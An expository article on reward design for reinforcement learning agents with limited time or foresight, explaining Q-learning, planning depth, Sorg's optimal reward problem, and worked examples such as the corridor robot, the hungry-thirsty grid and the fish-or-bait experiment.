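# Reward Design for Bounded Agents: Choosing Rewards for Learners That Learn Imperfectly

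## The two jobs a reward does

Reward design is the choice of the numerical signal that a reinforcement learning agent works to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of later scores. The designer has some measure of success in mind and usually gives the program that same measure as its reward. No other reward does better if the program has unlimited time and computing power. Real programs have limited amounts of both, so a different reward can produce better results by the designer's own measure. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) reports an experiment with a simulated forager that did not live long enough to benefit from fishing. The best reward punished the forager for eating fish, even though fish was the food its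 designer valued most.

### Agents, states and returns

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything those decisions act on. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

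Consider a robot in a corridor of three cells, with a charging dock just beyond the third. The state is the cell, the actions are left and right, and the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. Docking ends the run, and the next run starts in cell 1. An agent that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to go right from cell 1, since both actions bring 0. Agents therefore maximise an accumulated quantity, most often the discounted return:

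r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.98, and one on the hundredth counts for 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it makes an early reward worth more than a late one.

Most methods also make the Markov assumption, which is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The assumption holds in the corridor because cell 2 is the same place however the robot got there. It would fail if the robot's sensors reported only "corridor", because the robot would then need to know how many steps it had already taken to work out the way to the dock. The assumption saves a lot of memory because the agent can store one set of values per state without recording the path that led there.

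### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs no knowledge of how the environment works. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

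Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum runs over all actions b available in the new state. The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum.

Suppose that partway through training, the robot's entry for going right from cell 2 is 0.20 and its best entry in cell 3 is 0.50. The robot goes right from cell 2 and receives a reward of 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket is 0 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, and the new entry is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.495 = 0.2295. The estimate rises even though the reward was 0, because cell 3 already had a good value.

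Because each update uses the value of the next state, the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards slowly. If every entry starts at zero, the first successful run changes only the entry for the last step, which becomes 0.1. A second run straight to the dock raises the entry for cell 2 to 0.0099, and a third raises the entry for cell 1 to about 0.001. In a task with hundreds of steps between action and reward, the agent's lifetime may end before the early entries become useful.

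The agent also has to try actions that look inferior, or it would never correct its wrong estimates. The common method is to take a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Sorg's Q-learning agents use ε = 0.1. This randomness makes it harder to complete a task that requires a long unbroken sequence of actions, because at that setting an agent gets through ten steps without a random choice only about 35 per cent of the time.

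The table's starting values also affect exploration. If they are all zero and the rewards are mostly positive, the first action that brings a reward gets a higher value than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it. If the rewards are mostly negative, each action's value falls below those of the untried ones once the agent tests it, so the agent explores widely. A designer can produce this wide exploration by adding a negative constant c to every reward, which shifts the discounted return of an endless run by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, taking 0.01 off each reward lowers every true value by 1, which makes a table of zeros optimistic without changing the ranking of policies.

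Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observed the effect in a simulated grid with food and water. Their agents started with values close to zero. A reward that was positive after eating and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues write that this was presumably because the agent lacked the extra exploration that negative rewards would have caused.

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for its reward if the agent runs forever, keeps trying every action in every state, and uses suitable learning rates. An agent with a fixed lifetime has no such guarantee.

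### Planning to a fixed depth

Other agents use a model, meaning an estimate of where each action leads. The agent can build one by counting. If it has gone right from cell 2 ten times and reached cell 3 on eight of them, it estimates the probability of that move at 0.8. It then looks ahead a fixed number of steps d, the planning depth, by computing

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)·[r + γ·max Q_{d−1}(s′, b)], with Q₀ = 0.

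T(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability of reaching s′, r is the reward for that move, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value at each depth is calculated from the values one depth lower, down to depth zero, where every value is zero. An agent with planning depth 0 therefore acts at random, and one with planning depth 1 takes the action with the largest immediate reward.

With a perfect model and a planning depth of 3, such an agent in cell 1 of the corridor computes 0.98 for going right and 0 for going left, so it heads for the dock. At planning depth 2, the dock is out of range, so both actions score 0 and the agent picks one at random. With more experience, the Q-learning agent would eventually get to the dock, but only a greater planning depth would help this agent. Planning deeper takes much more computation. With four actions per step, an exhaustive search covers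 64 sequences at depth 3 and 65,536 at depth 8.

Both agents are bounded, the Q-learner by its lifetime and the planner by its depth. A reward earlier in the corridor would help both, even if the designer cared only about the dock.

### Evaluating and guiding

Sorg points out that in standard practice one reward function does two jobs. The designer adds up the rewards to evaluate how well the agent has done. The same rewards also guide the agent's behavior through the Q-learning update or the planner's sums.

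The two jobs have separate names so that a designer can vary one without changing the other. The objective reward is the designer's score for each step, and its total or average over the agent's life is the objective return. The internal reward is the one the agent maximises. If the designer changes only the objective reward, the agent behaves exactly as before but receives a different score. Changing only the internal reward alters the agent's behaviour, which is still scored by the same objective reward.

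*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separately considers the case where the preferences belong to a designer and a different agent does the learning, which it calls "objective goals". The designer may observe things that the agent cannot, so the record the designer scores may contain more information than the one the agent learns from.

Standard practice already uses slightly different measures for the two jobs. Sorg notes that designers often judge Q-learning agents by undiscounted returns but train them on discounted ones, because Q-learning needs the discount to converge in many environments. Engineers also use different rewards for the two jobs, usually without a theory. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Such a reward works for evaluation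 but is hard to learn from, so experts replace it with a denser one that they find by trial and error.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes several cases. The OpenAI team that trained agents for the video game Dota rewarded them with a weighted sum of many signals from the game. When the team rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. Sony's driving agent for the game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress around the track, and learned to follow a fast opponent and collect that reward without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking. The program that mastered Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move, which was enough when combined with deep networks and tree search. Because Go and Dota are different games, comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in results came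 from the learner, but the Go result shows that an agent can succeed with a sparse reward.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) gives cleaner evidence because it compares rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour, so they differ only in the guidance they give. In small environments, Q-learning agents learned faster from rewards that widened the gap in value between the best action and the others. They also learned faster from a penalty for every step than from a reward at the goal. This is expected when value estimates start at zero, since penalties make untried actions look better than tried ones. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) separates the two jobs in its experiments. A teacher designs a new reward to train the learner, but the learning curves still measure the original reward.

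### The critic inside the agent

One might object that the reward is part of the problem, so the designer should not change it. The usual diagram encourages this view by showing a critic in the environment that scores the agent.

Singh and colleagues argue that the diagram does not fit animals, because an animal's own dopamine system produces the reward signal, even when the food comes from outside. They therefore divide the environment into an external part, the physical world, and an internal part, which includes the rest of the animal's body and the critic. The learner makes decisions inside the organism, and all its rewards come from the internal part of its environment.

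Sorg applies the argument to machines. A robot's builder supplies its motors and sensors, the software that turns readings into states, and the code that turns readings into rewards. The outside world rarely contains a critic that sends suitable signals. Even when a person provides feedback by pressing a button, someone has to decide that a press counts as reward and how large that reward is. The critic is therefore part of what Sorg calls the "agent organism", the whole thing the designer builds, but it is outside the learning component, which cannot rewrite it. Copying the objective into the critic is also a design choice.

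The choice of reward may take only a few lines of code, but it has a large effect on what an agent learns. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post about the safety of future AI, gives the example of a board-game program that earns +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the two signs are swapped, the same program trains to become an expert at losing. The post also criticises reinforcement learning textbooks, saying that a 300-page one will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make a similar criticism of research, which they say takes an agent's goals as given and ignores how they relate to the designer's.

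Mathewson points out one advantage of an external reward: it gives different agents a common standard, which a reward inside each agent does not. This is a good reason to keep the objective reward fixed and apply it to every agent, but it is no reason to make the agents learn from that reward.

### Paying for the queen

Sorg gives the example of a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a punishment for losing match that objective exactly, but the signal comes only once per game. A Q-learning agent has to carry it back through dozens of moves, and a planner with a short planning depth values every line at zero until the game is almost over. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. The designer doesn't value the capture for its own sake, but it is a subgoal that gives the program a reward in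 the middle of the game.

The traditional advice is to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns reward for captures may learn to take pieces and lose games. Making the capture bonus small does not remove this danger. If the opponent offers the queen as bait for a checkmate just beyond the program's planning depth, and every other line scores zero, even a tiny bonus is enough to make the program take the queen. A program that could search to the end of the game would find the checkmate and avoid the capture, but it would not need the bonus.

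Whether the bonus helps therefore depends on how far this program looks ahead, how many games it has to learn from, and how often its opponents set such traps. The designer can find out by counting wins with and without the bonus, where a game the program loses after capturing the queen still counts as a loss. The optimal reward problem formalizes this comparison.

### When the designer cannot state the objective

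*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a different problem that also involves two reward functions. The designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. This designer departs from the objective unintentionally and may have no correct score to check the result against. The chess designer, by contrast, can state the objective in one line, departs from it on purpose when choosing an internal reward, and can still use it to check the result.

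Sorg illustrates the second position with a self-driving car. A designer might start by rewarding the car for reaching its destination and punishing it for crashing. The car then drives on the hard shoulder, because the designer didn't think to penalize that. Finding out what a designer really wants is called preference elicitation. Sorg sets this problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences and want the best possible agent for them. The theory of optimal rewards depends on that assumption because it ranks each candidate reward by the objective return it leads to. A misstated objective becomes hard to ignore when the learner or the task changes.

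## The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem is the problem of choosing, from a given set of candidates, the internal reward that leads a given agent in a given environment to the highest expected objective return. Sorg writes the solution as

R* = arg max_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

Here M is the environment, and G(R) is the agent G with R as its internal reward. The agent acts in the environment and produces a history h, the complete record of its observations and actions. U(h) is the objective return of that history. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices, so the same agent can produce many different histories. E is the average of U over those histories, weighted by their probability. 𝓡 is the reward search set, and "arg max" means the member of that set that makes this average largest.

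The internal reward R appears only inside the agent, so it affects the score only through what the agent does.

U consists of an objective reward for each step and a rule for combining these rewards, such as a sum over the lifetime, an average per step or a discounted sum. The agent G can be any procedure that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, including Q-learning and planning. The internal reward can also depend on the history, for example on how long ago the agent last tried an action.

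U scores the whole history, so mistakes made during learning count. Recent work on automated reward design often defines the best reward instead as the one whose trained policy scores highest. *MLREF* (2026) and *RDA* (2026), which present methods for writing reward functions with AI models, both use this definition. Suppose one reward makes a robot fall 500 times in training and then walk perfectly, while another makes it fall twice and then walk almost perfectly. Scoring only the trained policy favours the first reward, but scoring the whole history may favour the second. Sorg's definition suits a robot that learns on the job. Scoring only the trained policy makes more sense for a robot that trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

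### One corridor, three planners

The three-cell corridor with a charging dock at its end is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the designer counts dockings over a lifetime of 1,200 steps. The agent plans with a perfect model and breaks ties at random. If it goes left from cell 1, it stays in cell 1. The search set contains the objective reward, which is 1 for docking and 0 otherwise, and a second reward that adds a bonus of 0.1 to this each time the agent enters cell 3. The table gives the expected number of dockings.

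| Planning depth | Objective reward | Objective reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 171 | about 300 |
| 2 | about 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 0 |

With the objective reward, the depth-2 planner moves at random in cell 1 because the dock is out of range. The average trip therefore takes four steps instead of three. The bonus is within range from cell 1, so with it the robot goes straight down the corridor.

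The planner with depth 3 can already see the dock from cell 1, and the bonus stops it from ever docking. In cell 3, it can dock at once for a reward of 1, or it can step back to cell 2, return to cell 3 for the bonus and then dock, which is worth 0 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.08. It therefore steps back, and it makes the same choice every time it returns to cell 3. The planner with depth 2 docks because its plan ends before the delayed docking, so it values the detour at only 0.099.

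The solution is therefore the bonus for planning depths 1 and 2, and the objective reward for depth 3. Changing any other ingredient can also change the solution:

- **Environment.** If the corridor had only two cells, the planner with depth 2 would see the dock from the start, and a bonus for entering the last cell would gain it nothing.
- **Objective.** If the designer wanted the robot to inspect cell 3 as often as possible, the planner with depth 3 would do best with the bonus. It would behave exactly as before, but its 600 entries into cell 3 would now beat the 400 it makes with the docking reward.
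- **Search set.** If the set also contained a bonus of 0.01, that reward would be among the best for all three planners, because it is too small to make the detour worthwhile.

The lifetime matters little to these planners because they already have a perfect model, but the fish-or-bait experiment shows that it matters much more to an agent that has to learn.

### When a designer's preferences fit a reward

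The formula assumes that a designer's preferences can be expressed as an expected return. Sorg relies on a standard result of decision theory, which guarantees a suitable U under mild conditions. The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising the expected sum of a reward can capture all goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a suitable U that is also a sum of rewards exists exactly when the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is roughly that what has already happened does not change how one ranks two possible futures.

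The paper extends this result to its "objective goals" case, where the designer and the agent are separate. The designer computes a reward from its own observations, applies any discount, and sends the result to the agent, which only has to sum these rewards. The same five axioms, applied to the designer's histories, determine whether a suitable reward exists.

The separation helps with some goals that otherwise break the axioms. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. A designer who strongly dislikes variable totals wants the agent to choose the opposite of whatever came first. A reward can express this wish if it depends on a record that includes the first outcome, but not if it depends only on the agent's current situation. The separation does not help with every goal. For example, a designer might want a taxi to be as punctual as possible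 while keeping its expected energy use below a limit. The paper shows that goals with such a constraint can violate two of the axioms, independence and continuity, so no single reward expresses them.

In this extended version, the designer still gives the agent a reward that matches the designer's preferences. The theorem covers how such a reward ranks policies, but not whether an agent with limited time or foresight will find the higher-ranked ones. The docking reward ranks policies correctly for all three planners in the corridor, but two of them do better with a different reward. A designer can therefore use the axioms to determine whether an objective reward exists, but choosing the internal reward is a separate problem.

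### The guarantee and its limits

Sorg's definition guarantees that the optimal reward R* performs at least as well as the objective reward R_O if R_O is in the search set 𝓡. Let J(R) be the expected objective return when the agent uses internal reward R. By definition, J(R*) ≥ J(R) for every R in 𝓡, including R_O.

The proof makes no assumption about how the agent works, and it holds even if the agent discounts its rewards and the designer does not. R* may only tie with R_O, as it does when the agent can fully maximise the objective return. The guarantee holds only on average, so in a particular life the agent may still do worse with R* than with R_O.

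Designers rarely know J(R), so they estimate it by averaging results over a number of simulated lives. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose a designer tests 3,240 rewards that are all equally good, with independent and normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will on average be about three and a half standard errors too high. The reward with the highest estimate may therefore be worse than R_O, even though R_O was in the set. The designer can guard against this by simulating new lives to test that reward and R_O again.

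The guarantee also doesn't account for the training needed to search for a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use AI models to write and revise rewards, describes one round of such a search, in which a language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. Each reward needed its own training run of a million steps. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

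Sorg acknowledges that the dissertation ignores the computation used in searching for a reward, and suggests comparing reward search with devoting the same computation to the agent itself or to its other settings. This comparison matters in the corridor, where one extra step of planning depth raises the depth-2 planner from 300 dockings to 400, as the bonus does, without a reward search.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the score that the designer computes. In a small human study in *A Bird's-Eye View*, 9 of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's score for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A better search would only have found more such policies.

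### Evolution as the designer

Singh and colleagues first stated the optimal reward problem in 2009, in terms of animals. In their version, evolution is the designer and the objective return is fitness (in nature, reproductive success). The internal reward is whatever an animal finds pleasant or painful from birth.

According to the psychologist Clark Hull, animals act to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and anything else becomes rewarding only through association with those needs. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes behaviour that doesn't fit this theory. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance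 to associate exploring with food. Exploring also stays appealing when no other reward follows it, whereas a learned association would fade. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it helped animals to survive and reproduce.

An animal may be born into any of many environments, so the 2009 definition averages fitness over a distribution of environments as well as over the chance events within each one. Sorg's formula has only one environment, but it is equally general. Imagine an environment that begins by drawing one of the originals at random and then behaves like that one for the agent's whole life. The expected return in this combined environment is

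P(M₁)·E[U in M₁] + P(M₂)·E[U in M₂] + …

This is the average that Singh and colleagues maximise, so the same reward is best in both versions. The agent does not see which environment was drawn, so its current observation may not be enough to predict what happens next. For example, the same corner might contain food in one life and water in another. Sorg's definition allows for this because the probability of the next observation can depend on the whole history, which gradually reveals which environment the agent is in.

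### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. At the start of each life, the simulation places food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, where they stay until the life ends. The agent can eat, drink, or move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the relief lasts ten steps on average.

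The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it cannot eat while it is thirsty, so it has to keep travelling between the food and the water.

The agents used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Their state consisted of their position in the grid, whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. The internal reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each candidate was a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates. The best one they found was:

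| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row mostly reflects fitness, because it gives a large reward for having eaten. The odd-looking 1.0 for being thirsty as well has little effect, because the agent cannot eat while thirsty and reaches that state only when thirst returns just as it eats. The agent spends most of its time hungry, in the top row, where it loses 0.04 more on each step if it is also thirsty.

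This small penalty gives water a value of its own. Each drink saves the agent 0.04 per step until thirst returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, that saving is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.37, while a meal is worth 0.51 more than going hungry for that step. The agent can therefore learn to look for water before it discovers that drinking makes eating possible. Without the penalty, water becomes valuable only after the reward for food has spread back through the Q-table along the whole route from food to water.

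Singh and colleagues compared this reward with fitness-based rewards, which assign one value to steps that bring fitness and another to all others. These don't depend on thirst, so their thirst penalty is zero. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. A penalty of 0.4 would make one drink worth about seven meals. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best reward overall did, so the agent ate too little.

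Singh and colleagues gave every candidate reward the best learning rate and exploration rate they could find for it on a coarse grid, so poor tuning for the fitness-based rewards does not explain the gap. The differences in fitness were also far too large to be due to chance, with p-values below 10⁻⁵. The main reservation is the amount of computation required. An agent lives for 75,000 steps, but running even a single life for each candidate takes 243 million steps, and the researchers ran many lives for each, at several settings.

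The experiment also shows which knowledge can be built into a reward and which the agent has to learn. In every environment in the distribution, the agent must drink before it can eat, so a fixed reward can encode that fact. The positions of the food and water change from one life to the next, so the agent has to learn them. One agent learned to move up and down the corridor between its food and its water, and its policy was mostly random in the rooms it rarely visited.

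### Learning to open boxes before they contain food

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues used the same grid to test whether the best reward would encourage something like play. The grid has two boxes in randomly chosen corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half open for one step, and the agent must eat the prey inside on that step before it escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. They searched 54,000 rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes.

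In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward gave −0.01 to a hungry agent when one box was half open and −0.05 in every other hungry state, so opening a box raised the reward slightly even when it was empty. The agent learned to find and open the boxes during the first half of its life and began eating at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent had to learn from step 10,000 onwards that opening a box leads to food.

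The rewards also led to different habits. The agent with the best reward went back and forth between the boxes, which works well because walking to the other box usually takes less time than waiting for an open one to close. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited.

The agent could not have learned during the first 10,000 steps that food was coming. The search for a reward accounted for the food because Singh and colleagues scored each reward over complete lives, including the second half. They argue that evolution also selects on the outcomes of whole lives, so it can favour an activity such as animal play, whose benefits come much later. They also conclude that intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake, is not sharply distinct from motivation by a specific outcome such as food. In their view, the two differ only in how directly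 the activity leads to evolutionary success.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, later used the same approach to ask why people quickly get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They gave Q-learning agents the internal reward

w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

where r is the objective reward, Q(s, a) is what the agent had come to expect, and ρ (rho) is a level to which it aspires. They then searched for the best weights and the best ρ. The two extra terms helped agents to learn faster and earn more objective reward in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or changed over time. If the internal reward stands for momentary happiness, as Dubey and colleagues suppose, these agents were more successful but less happy.

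The last term works partly by encouraging exploration, because subtracting ρ from every reward amounts to adding a negative constant. But agents did worse when the aspiration level was too high, and when many of their options were nearly alike, they remained dissatisfied without performing any better.

### Why people fear snakes

Economists had already developed a similar argument about human tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people evolved to want food and sex for their own sake, when natural selection favors only successful descendants. They proved that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about descendants. Real people process information imperfectly, and desires for things like food and sex can compensate for the resulting mistakes.

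In their model, a person decides whether to accept an option, such as some food that is risky to obtain. The chance of success, meaning survival and reproduction, is p after accepting and q after rejecting. The person sees only a noisy signal of each, and must interpret both signals by the same rule even if one is much less reliable. Evolution cannot tailor the person's beliefs to each situation, but it can attach a utility y to the act of accepting, on a scale where success is worth 1. The person accepts when y + δ is above zero, where δ is the person's estimate of p − q. The best y satisfies

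E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The person should therefore feel undecided exactly when the two choices are equally good on average. Someone who interprets the signals correctly already does this at y = 0, so they gain nothing from a taste for the act itself.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the person's signal of q is pure noise between 0 and 1. With y = 0, the person succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best utility has y = 1/3, which raises this to 52.5 per cent. A person who knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste recovers four ninths of the loss from the bad signal.

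In this model, a good utility corrects the mistake a person makes when nearly undecided, rather than measuring how valuable the act is. Courtship, for instance, matters a great deal to reproduction, but Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex and know what leads to it need no separate taste for courtship.

The same reasoning explains why many people fear snakes, including ones they know to be harmless, while few people fear mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in every 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once. But people who fall ill discover their mistake and stop eating the mushrooms, while a walker who gets home safely learns nothing and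 goes back. Over 365 crossings, the chance of a fatal bite is 31 per cent. A general fear of snakes that persists even when someone insists the swamp is safe protects people from a mistake they would not live to correct. The figures are invented, so the example illustrates why such a fear would be useful but is not evidence that it evolved for this reason.

Sorg describes using rewards to offset an agent's computational limits as the computational counterpart of this idea. The limits differ somewhat, because the person in the main model makes a single decision with faulty beliefs, while the hungry-thirsty agent has sound methods but too little time to learn. An account by the economist Arthur Robson, which Samuelson and Swinkels regard as complementary to theirs, is closer to the agent's situation. In Robson's account, people have too few children to use them as evidence of which foods are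 good, but a built-in taste for certain nutrients gives them feedback at every meal.

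## The fish-or-bait experiment

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the best reward still favoured eating, which was what the designer counted. In Sorg's fish-or-bait experiment, the best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. The agent can eat worms, which are easy to find, or use them as bait to catch fish. Fish are worth 25 times as much to the designer, but the agent needs far longer to learn how to catch them. Sorg kept the world and the learning method the same and varied the length of the agent's life. For some lifetimes, the best internal reward rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish.

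### The grid and the learner

The world is a 6-by-6 grid. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right corner has an endless supply of fish. Barriers block movement between some cells. The agent can move north, south, east or west, pick up a worm, or eat. A move always succeeds unless it would take the agent off the grid or through a barrier, in which case the agent stays where it is.

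The effect of eating depends on the agent's location:

- At the worm corner, the agent eats a worm. It can stay there and eat one at every step.
- At the fish corner, the agent eats a fish, but only if it is carrying a worm. Otherwise nothing happens.
- Anywhere else, the agent eats the worm it is carrying, if it has one.

The agent can carry only one worm at a time. To eat a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it to the other corner without eating it, and eat the fish there. Then it has to walk back for the next worm.

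The agent is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. The objective reward is 1.0 when it is satiated, 0.04 when it is hungry and 0 when it is famished. The objective return is the sum of these rewards over the agent's lifetime. Sorg tested lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in intervals of 1,000.

The end of a lifetime can mean either that the designer stops counting or that the environment stops providing food. Both give the same objective return, so Sorg treats the experiment as a test of how the best reward depends on both the designer's objective and the environment.

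The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate ε of 0.1, and every entry in its table starts at zero. Its state consists of its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger level. These three variables are enough to predict what each action will do, so the Markov assumption holds. The table is small, with at most 216 states and six actions for each.

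The state does not include the time, so an agent with a given reward behaves the same way during its first 1,000 steps whether it will live for 5,000 steps or 50,000. The designer knows the lifetime and can account for it when choosing the reward.

Each internal reward in the search set consists of three numbers, one for each hunger level. For each number, Sorg tried 0, the values from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, the values from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the negatives of all these. That makes 39 values per hunger level and 59,319 possible rewards. Allowing numbers larger than 1 would not produce new kinds of behaviour. Because the table starts at zero, multiplying all three numbers by 10 multiplies every entry by 10, so the action with the highest entry stays the same.

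### Giving the objective reward a fair chance

With the objective reward in its original form, the agent explores little for a reason unrelated to its goals. Its table starts at zero and the first reward it finds will probably be a worm, so it settles for worms. An internal reward could beat this agent merely by making it explore more.

Sorg therefore compared the best internal reward with the best shifted version of the objective reward. The shifted version adds a constant c, giving 1.0 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c when the agent is famished. Sorg chose the best c between −1 and 1 separately for each lifetime. The shift adds the same total to every life of a given length, so it does not change which lives the designer prefers.

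The shift changes how optimistic a table of zeros is. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with rewards shifted by c and a table of zeros makes the same choices as an agent with unshifted rewards and a table that starts at −100c. A shift of −0.05 is therefore equivalent to starting every entry at 5.

A starting value of 5 is optimistic here because it exceeds the return the agent can easily get. Eating a worm at every step forever has a discounted return of 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. If the table starts at 3, the entry for eating becomes 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (0.04 + 0.99 × 3) = 3.001 after the first worm. This is higher than the entries for the untried actions, so the agent keeps eating. If the table starts at 5, the same calculation gives 4.999, which is lower than the entries for the untried actions, so the agent tries those next. One of them is picking up a worm, which is the first step towards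 fishing.

The dividing line is a starting value of 4, which corresponds to c = −0.04. At that value of c, the shifted reward for a worm, 0.04 + c, is zero. The shift encourages the agent to settle for worms when this reward is positive and to keep exploring when it is negative.

The shifted rewards are a strong baseline, but Sorg notes that they do not include every reward that preserves the designer's ranking. Many of the shifted rewards also fall between the values in the search set, so the guarantee for optimal rewards does not cover them, and only the experiment can show how they compare.

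### The switch from worms to fish

With the best internal reward for each lifetime, agents got almost all of their objective return from worms if they lived for 25,000 steps or less, and from fish if they lived for 26,000 steps or more. With the best shifted objective reward, the switch to fish came only at a lifetime of about 40,000 steps.

The best internal reward produced a higher average return at every lifetime length. Its advantage was small for lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps and then grew quickly. From 40,000 steps onwards, it stayed at about 450 points, the equivalent of 450 fish. Each average comes from 200 simulated lives.

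Sorg also followed two agents over time, one with the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and one with the best reward for 26,000. The first quickly found the worms and got a steady return from them. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but then earned more per step and overtook the first by step 26,000. An extra 1,000 steps of life therefore made a completely different reward the best choice, even though the two rewards lead to nearly the same return at that point.

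A rough calculation, which is not in the dissertation, shows how these numbers fit together. Suppose that an agent earns b per step from worms or f per step from fishing, and that it earns nothing during the t steps it takes to learn to fish. The two ways of life bring the same return over a lifetime L when

b·L = f·(L − t)

With b = 0.04, t = 12,000 and L = 26,000, worms bring 1,040 points. Fishing has to earn the same amount in the remaining 14,000 steps, so f is about 0.074, or one fish every 13.5 steps. This rate is plausible. The two corners are five moves apart in a straight line, so a round trip takes at least 12 steps, including one to pick up the worm and one to eat the fish, and random actions make it longer.

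At this rate, fishing forever has a discounted return of about 7, compared with 4 for eating worms forever. Given unlimited time, an agent using the objective reward would therefore learn to fish, even though discounting reduces the value of the more distant food. A short-lived agent runs out of time before it learns to do so.

The same equation gives an estimate of how long an agent with the objective reward takes to learn to fish. For a switch at 40,000 steps, worms bring 1,600 points. An agent fishing at 0.074 points per step would need about 21,500 steps to earn that many, which leaves about 18,500 steps for learning, or 6,500 more than with the best internal reward. The table shows the estimated returns.

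| Lifetime | Worms only | Fishing, learned in 12,000 steps | Fishing, learned in 18,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 800 | 590 | 110 |
| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 560 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 1,340 | 850 |
| 40,000 | 1,600 | 2,080 | 1,600 |
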